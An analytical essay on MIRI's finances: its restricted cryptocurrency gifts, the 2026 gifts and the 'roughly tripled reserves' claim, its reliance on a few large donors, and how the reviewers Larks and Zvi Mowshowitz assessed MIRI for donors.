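Donor-restricted net assets are higher than the locked part of the gift because they also include money for other purposes. Until 2024, most of that money was for the AI Impacts project. By the end of 2025, nearly all of the remaining $195,310 was for the Eisenstat Research Program, according to MIRI's *Financial Statements*.

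The other reason is how MIRI seems to have recorded the tokens. MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024) and *Financial Statements* (2025) both show time-restricted balances exactly $492,468 above the donor's schedule. That is close to the $495,133 loss MIRI booked on asset sales in 2021. MIRI probably valued the tokens at $16.1 million when they arrived, sold them for 3 percent less, and kept the higher figure as the basis for the restriction. If so, the restricted balance at each year-end included about half a million dollars that MIRI never had available to spend.

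The last two columns show that the limit did not restrict MIRI's spending. MIRI could have spent more than twice what it did in 2024 without needing any of the locked money. The limit would have mattered only if MIRI had tried to expand very quickly.

### The gifts of 2026 and the claim of tripled reserves

In January 2026 a donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to cover the shortfall in its December fundraiser. MIRI didn't say in its post about the gift where the money came from, but its list of largest contributors includes a new anonymous Ethereum investor in 2026, who is almost certainly the same person. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, also founded Good Ventures, so MIRI was again receiving money from the fortune that funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

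In June 2026 MIRI wrote that the December donations and the new gifts had together "roughly tripled our reserves", a claim that can be checked against the audited accounts.

| | |
|---|---:|
| Net assets, 31 December 2025 | $12.37M |
| Gift from Moskovitz | +$10.00M |
| Anonymous gift | +$2.90M |
| Matching grant from the 2025 fundraiser | +$1.60M |
| Total | $26.87M |

The total is 2.2 times the net assets at the end of 2025. With spending of $8 million a year, it would last about 40 months from 1 January 2026.

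This calculation treats net assets as reserves, although they include $0.2 million of equipment and a similar amount of restricted money. It assumes that MIRI received both gifts in full and can spend them freely, that its investments held their value, and that it had no other income. It also assumes that the 2025 accounts included none of the matching grant. If they included all of it, the total falls to $25.3 million and the runway to 38 months. The result depends most on spending. At $10 million a year, the upper end of MIRI's budget projections, $26.87 million would last 32 months.

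MIRI's claim that its reserves "roughly tripled" looks more accurate when measured from an earlier starting point, the $10 million it had forecast for the end of 2025. Adding the $3.4 million from the fundraiser and the $12.9 million in new gifts gives $26.3 million, or 2.6 times the forecast. Reserves would have tripled exactly if MIRI had started with about $8.2 million, so "roughly tripled" is a generous rounding. MIRI had also probably spent more than $3 million of the money by June, but it was still in a much stronger position than in December.

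### Dependence on a few donors

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated on 30 April 2026, counts 4,872 contributors over MIRI's history. Open Philanthropy is the largest named donor, at $15,925,143, followed by Buterin at $5,411,216 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $3,372,000. The list leaves out anonymous donors and Moskovitz, so it understates how concentrated MIRI's funding is.

Open Philanthropy's total rose by $1.17 million from the October 2025 copy without explanation. MIRI may have started counting grants for AI Impacts, but that is a guess. The October copy also doesn't list the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the largest donors, although the fund's grants to MIRI had reached nearly $900,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum.

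With the missing donors added, the six largest are:

| Donor | Total given |
|---|---:|
| Anonymous donor of the 2021 tokens | about $16.6M |
| Open Philanthropy | $15.9M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0M |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.4M |
| Anonymous donor of 2026 | $2.9M |

These six donors gave about $54 million, or about two thirds of the roughly $82 million MIRI has taken in since 2010. The $82 million is the sum of revenue on its tax returns through 2024, gifts and grants in the 2025 audit, the 2026 gifts and the whole matching grant. The six donors' share of donations is probably a little higher than two thirds, because the total includes some conference and investment income.

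The donors are also less independent of one another than they appear in the table. Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy gave nearly a third of the $82 million, although a small part of Open Philanthropy's money came from other funders. People whom MIRI identifies as cryptocurrency investors or developers gave about another third.

Gifts this large are hard to plan for. MIRI had not expected the ether in 2017 or Buterin's gift in 2021, and the donor of the $2.9 million approached MIRI. Grants from regular funders can also be hard to predict. In its 2019 reserves estimates, MIRI counted on $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had given that amount the year before, but it received $300,000.

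MIRI holds very little cryptocurrency. It held $196,385 of it at the end of 2025, nearly all in Stellar lumens, which had lost 40 percent of their value that year. The larger risk is that falling prices make its donors poorer. MIRI wrote that the slump of late 2025 "may have reduced that channel of giving", but donations do not closely follow prices. The Canadian gift of 2018 came after prices had fallen, and an Ethereum investor gave $2.9 million just after the weak quarter that MIRI described.

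A fall in the stock market could shrink MIRI's portfolio and make donors less willing to give. Large reserves would give MIRI time to cut spending or look for another donor. But if MIRI spent $8 million a year and had no new income, it would drop below its goal of two years' runway in the first half of 2027. If ordinary donors gave $1.8 million every year, matching the 2025 fundraiser, MIRI would still need another $6.2 million a year. A gift the size of Moskovitz's would cover that gap for about 19 months.

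## What outside reviewers told donors about MIRI's finances

From 2016 to 2021, the pseudonymous writer Larks published annual reviews of AI safety charities on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their donations to do as much good as possible. The last was *2021 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. In the 2018 edition, Larks compared the task to GiveWell's reviews of global health charities, and knew of nobody else doing it for AI safety. Some donors used the reviews as a shortcut. Slate Star Codex's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* told readers who only wanted to know which groups Larks liked best to search for the conclusions.

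### How Larks judged a charity

Larks read the papers each group had produced that year and weighed them against its budget. Larks gave outreach little weight, partly because papers are easier to measure. Larks also believed that progress depended on persuading AI researchers, and that taking policy arguments to the general public probably did more harm than good. By that standard, MIRI would get little or no credit for the half of its 2025 spending that went on outreach.

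To judge how urgently a group needed money, Larks estimated how long its reserves would last:

years of reserves = (cash + grants) ÷ (next year's budget − funding already committed for the year)

Larks thought one year of reserves was enough, because it left plenty of time to raise more. This charity or another could be using any money beyond that now, Larks argued, and a charity that doesn't have to convince donors of its value is more likely to go astray. Larks recognized that if donors want a charity to hold less than it wants to, it may cut its spending to make the money last, which makes donors think it needs even less, until its budget reaches zero. Larks accepted that outcome because the money would go to groups that would use it sooner.

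MIRI's net assets covered more than a year of spending in all six years that Larks reviewed. Dividing its net assets at the end of each year by the next year's spending gives about 18 months for 2016, 25 for 2017, 18 for 2018, 13 for 2019, 17 for 2020 and 67 for 2021. Subtracting committed grants from the spending, as Larks's formula does, would raise these figures. The 2021 figure reflects that year's cryptocurrency gifts, and falls to 35 months without donor-restricted money.

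A charity could still be worth funding even if it did not need money urgently. In 2017 Larks described MIRI's work as a long-shot bet on its own view of the strategic landscape, but considered MIRI "basically irreplaceable" if that view was correct. Comparing output with budgets, Larks singled out the much smaller Global Catastrophic Risk Institute for producing so much on so little money. Larks had no formula for weighing rare research against cheaper, more conventional research, and admitted to doing it subjectively.

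### Checking the 2018 figures

In December 2018 Larks reported that MIRI had reserves for about 1.5 years and expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019, not counting a possible office purchase. Both numbers came from MIRI and imply reserves of about $7.2 million. The tax filings show net assets of $8.9 million at the end of 2018 and spending of $6.05 million in 2019. Both filed figures are about a quarter higher than Larks's, so the estimate of 18 months was still almost exactly right.

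Part of the $1.7 million gap in assets comes from the winter fundraiser, which raised $951,817 and was still running when the review came out. Net assets also include property and money for AI Impacts, which MIRI left out of its own figures.

The spending gap has more to do with growth. MIRI roughly doubled its staff after 2017 and hired more people in 2019 than in 2018. MIRI later said its 2019 spending was in line with the high end of estimates it had revised internally in the first quarter of that year. Donors who read the review in December therefore relied on a budget that MIRI revised within about three months.

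The treatment of grants could affect estimates of how long MIRI's money would last as much as the budget did. Open Philanthropy was then giving MIRI about $1.25 million a year. Larks's formula subtracts that from the $4.8 million budget, so the same $7.2 million would last 24 months instead of 18. But MIRI generally included expected grants in its reserves, and if it had done so here, subtracting them from the budget would count the same money twice. Larks warned that the comparisons between groups were only suggestive, partly because some groups shared much more financial information than others.

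Larks also disliked the way much of this money reached charities. In the 2018 review, Larks called matching offers tied to one charity "somewhat dishonest" and made a similar complaint about Open Philanthropy's practice of sometimes covering only half of a charity's needs. Larks argued that this at best made the charity spend money on marketing and other donors spend time on research, and at worst left good projects without funding. MIRI was a clear example, since Open Philanthropy had aimed to pay for about half of its budget since 2017. Larks was more positive about the poker players' 2018 matching drive, which seemed to offer MIRI money it would not otherwise get.

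### Judging research that donors could not read

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Larks had understood a year earlier that MIRI would do some secret research alongside its public work, but had not expected nearly all of its research to become secret. MIRI had published essentially nothing in 2018 apart from a few pieces, such as a series of blog posts on how to reason about agents that are part of their own environment, so Larks could see its spending but very little of its output.

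Larks took MIRI's reason seriously. Some AI safety research might help people build dangerous systems, and a charity shouldn't have to release it early to please donors. But a group might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, enjoyed believing it had exciting secrets, or was doing something wrong. Donors would invite abuse if they funded every charity that claimed its work was important and secret, but refusing to fund such work would reward charities for revealing things that should stay private.

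Larks considered several ways for donors to deal with MIRI's secret research. Donors could rely on the researchers' moral character, but Larks did not trust the people at MIRI, or at many other organisations, that much. Employees might expose wrongdoing without revealing dangerous ideas. The most practical idea was for large donors to read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else, but Larks knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

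Around the end of 2025, a MIRI employee wrote on the forum that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, though it had been the right bet. MIRI spent $14.5 million on all its work in those two years. For this project at least, the most mundane of Larks's explanations was close to the truth. Outside donors had no way to tell at the time whether the project was going well.

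### Why Larks stopped, and whether small donors still mattered

In 2022 Larks announced that there would be no review that year. The reviews took a lot of time, Larks was busy and no longer needed them to stay involved in the community, and conflicts of interest had built up. In the 2021 edition Larks had warned readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation reviewed, because another ethical obligation made it impossible to disclose every conflict.

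The remaining reason was that large funders had left small donors with less to add. Larks argued that if Open Philanthropy or the cryptocurrency exchange FTX already supported a large group, a small gift would mostly replace money they would have given anyway. If they had turned the group down, a small donor who disagreed was probably wrong. If they had never heard of a small group, Larks probably hadn't either. People who replied thought the reviews might have become more valuable, because large funders could read them and change their minds.

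The argument depended on large funders continuing to give, and FTX collapsed a few months later. Open Philanthropy's regular grants to MIRI had already ended, but MIRI had little need for another grant after the gifts of 2021, so this did not show that Open Philanthropy had rejected it. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main backer, later stopped funding several categories of AI safety work, which made a lack of Open Philanthropy support a weaker sign that a group's work was poor.

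When MIRI returned to small donors in December 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched most of the $1.8 million that MIRI received from individuals. Each matched dollar therefore brought in money from a large funder, which was the opposite of the effect Larks had described.

The two large gifts of early 2026 fit Larks's argument better. If small donors had given more, the anonymous donor who offered to cover the fundraiser's shortfall might have given less. Individuals gave about 11 percent of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised from the fundraiser and the two gifts. Larks was too pessimistic about how much small donors could add, but was right that large donors would determine how much money MIRI had.

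### Zvi Mowshowitz's recommendations

In *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed groups he thought worth supporting and rated each on how much money it could use and on his confidence in it. He had been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021 and again in 2024, which meant reading applications and proposing how to divide the fund's money.

MIRI got the top rating, "high," for both funding need and confidence. High funding need means a group could probably make good use of more than about $2 million, and high confidence means Mowshowitz knew enough to consider it at least a good pick. He thought MIRI had accomplished a lot and should have the money to pursue whatever strategy it believed in, even where he disagreed. But he advised people to donate only if they shared MIRI's view of the world, and he called its turn away from technical research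 a bad sign for the world.

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) kept both ratings and added that MIRI's book was at least a modest success on its own terms. He also repeated a remark from 2024 that research still seemed to be a large part of MIRI's budget. Research was half of MIRI's spending in 2024 but fell to 23 percent in 2025. Donors could not have seen this drop because the 2025 accounts were not yet available.

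Mowshowitz rated MIRI's funding need as high in 2024, when it had enough money for about two years of spending and had just decided not to hold a fundraiser. His rating was about whether MIRI could use more money, rather than urgency in Larks's sense. MIRI's plans a year later suggest that it could. MIRI (2025) did not know whether it would hire one or two people for its communications team or many more, partly because it did not know how much money it would have.

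The two reviewers also disagreed about reserves. Larks worried that a financially secure charity would stop answering to its donors. Mowshowitz thought that constantly having to justify one's existence seriously damages good work, and that a little overfunding is therefore not a big problem. He also argued that donors who only give when a project is in danger reward charities for putting their best work at risk. MIRI's history gives some support to both views, because its reserves let it change its mission without first finding donors for the new one. That looks like useful freedom to people who agree with the change, but to those who gave money for research it looks like a lack of accountability.

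Mowshowitz said he had too little time to seriously investigate every promising applicant and relied heavily on rules of thumb. He left out groups he considered poor choices, so his list contains only favourable verdicts. His entries for MIRI give no figures for its income, spending or reserves.

He disclosed a conflict of interest over Lightcone Infrastructure, his top recommendation in 2025, because he sat on the board of its former parent charity, but he disclosed none in his entries for MIRI. He was again a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, when the fund provided the match for MIRI's fundraiser. Donors who treated the match and his recommendation as independent endorsements may have been counting some of the same judgement twice.

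In his 2024 list, Mowshowitz also recommended two research efforts that MIRI no longer wanted to pay for. One was a two-person project led by Sam Eisenstat at MIRI, for which MIRI now holds restricted donations. The other was the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, which had to find its own funding after MIRI changed direction.

Mowshowitz (2026) did not publish a 2026 edition, explaining in *Giving Tuesday* on 1 December that he had not had time to update the list. He wrote instead about his current top picks and Lightcone Commons, a platform where funders can share the cost of projects and get advice from grant evaluators. His ratings of MIRI therefore predate the $12.9 million it received in early 2026 and are not a reliable guide to how much it needs now.

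### A request for outputs and budgets

A reader commenting on MIRI's forum post about its 2025 fundraiser asked for a list of what MIRI had produced and spent over the last several years. The reader believed that MIRI kept most of its work secret, and thought this might be reasonable when asking large private donors for money but seemed a poor way to raise it from the public. The reader suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still describe the others and break down their costs. For the dangerous ones, it could share whatever was safe, such as the hours of work, the type of project and whether it was still going.

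The employee who replied, speaking personally, said that MIRI published no complete list mainly because it wanted to stay free to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. Secrecy was not the main reason. The employee added that MIRI sought donors who were comfortable with this, and that those who wanted to fund a specific, measurable result should give it less.

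The reader objected that many other charities also change direction or take on very different projects, and still have to explain to donors which ones worked and what they cost. Pressed for examples, the employee called the book and MIRI's earlier research on the foundations of agency clear successes, and the push of 2020 and 2021 a justified failure. The employee said MIRI did not divide up a fixed budget but paid for a core administration, drew on a general pool of money for projects it thought worthwhile, and asked allies to fund particular projects if it fell short.

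MIRI's public accounts already provide much of the requested budget information, since they break down each year's spending by function and type of cost. The tax returns also describe some of MIRI's work.

Donors still can't connect the spending to the results. They can see that outreach contractors and advertising cost about $1.3 million in 2025, but not how much of that was spent on the book. The accounts also don't show the cost of the failed research push. MIRI could publish that figure without revealing any of the research, and similar figures in 2018 would have given Larks at least a rough idea of what the secret work was costing.
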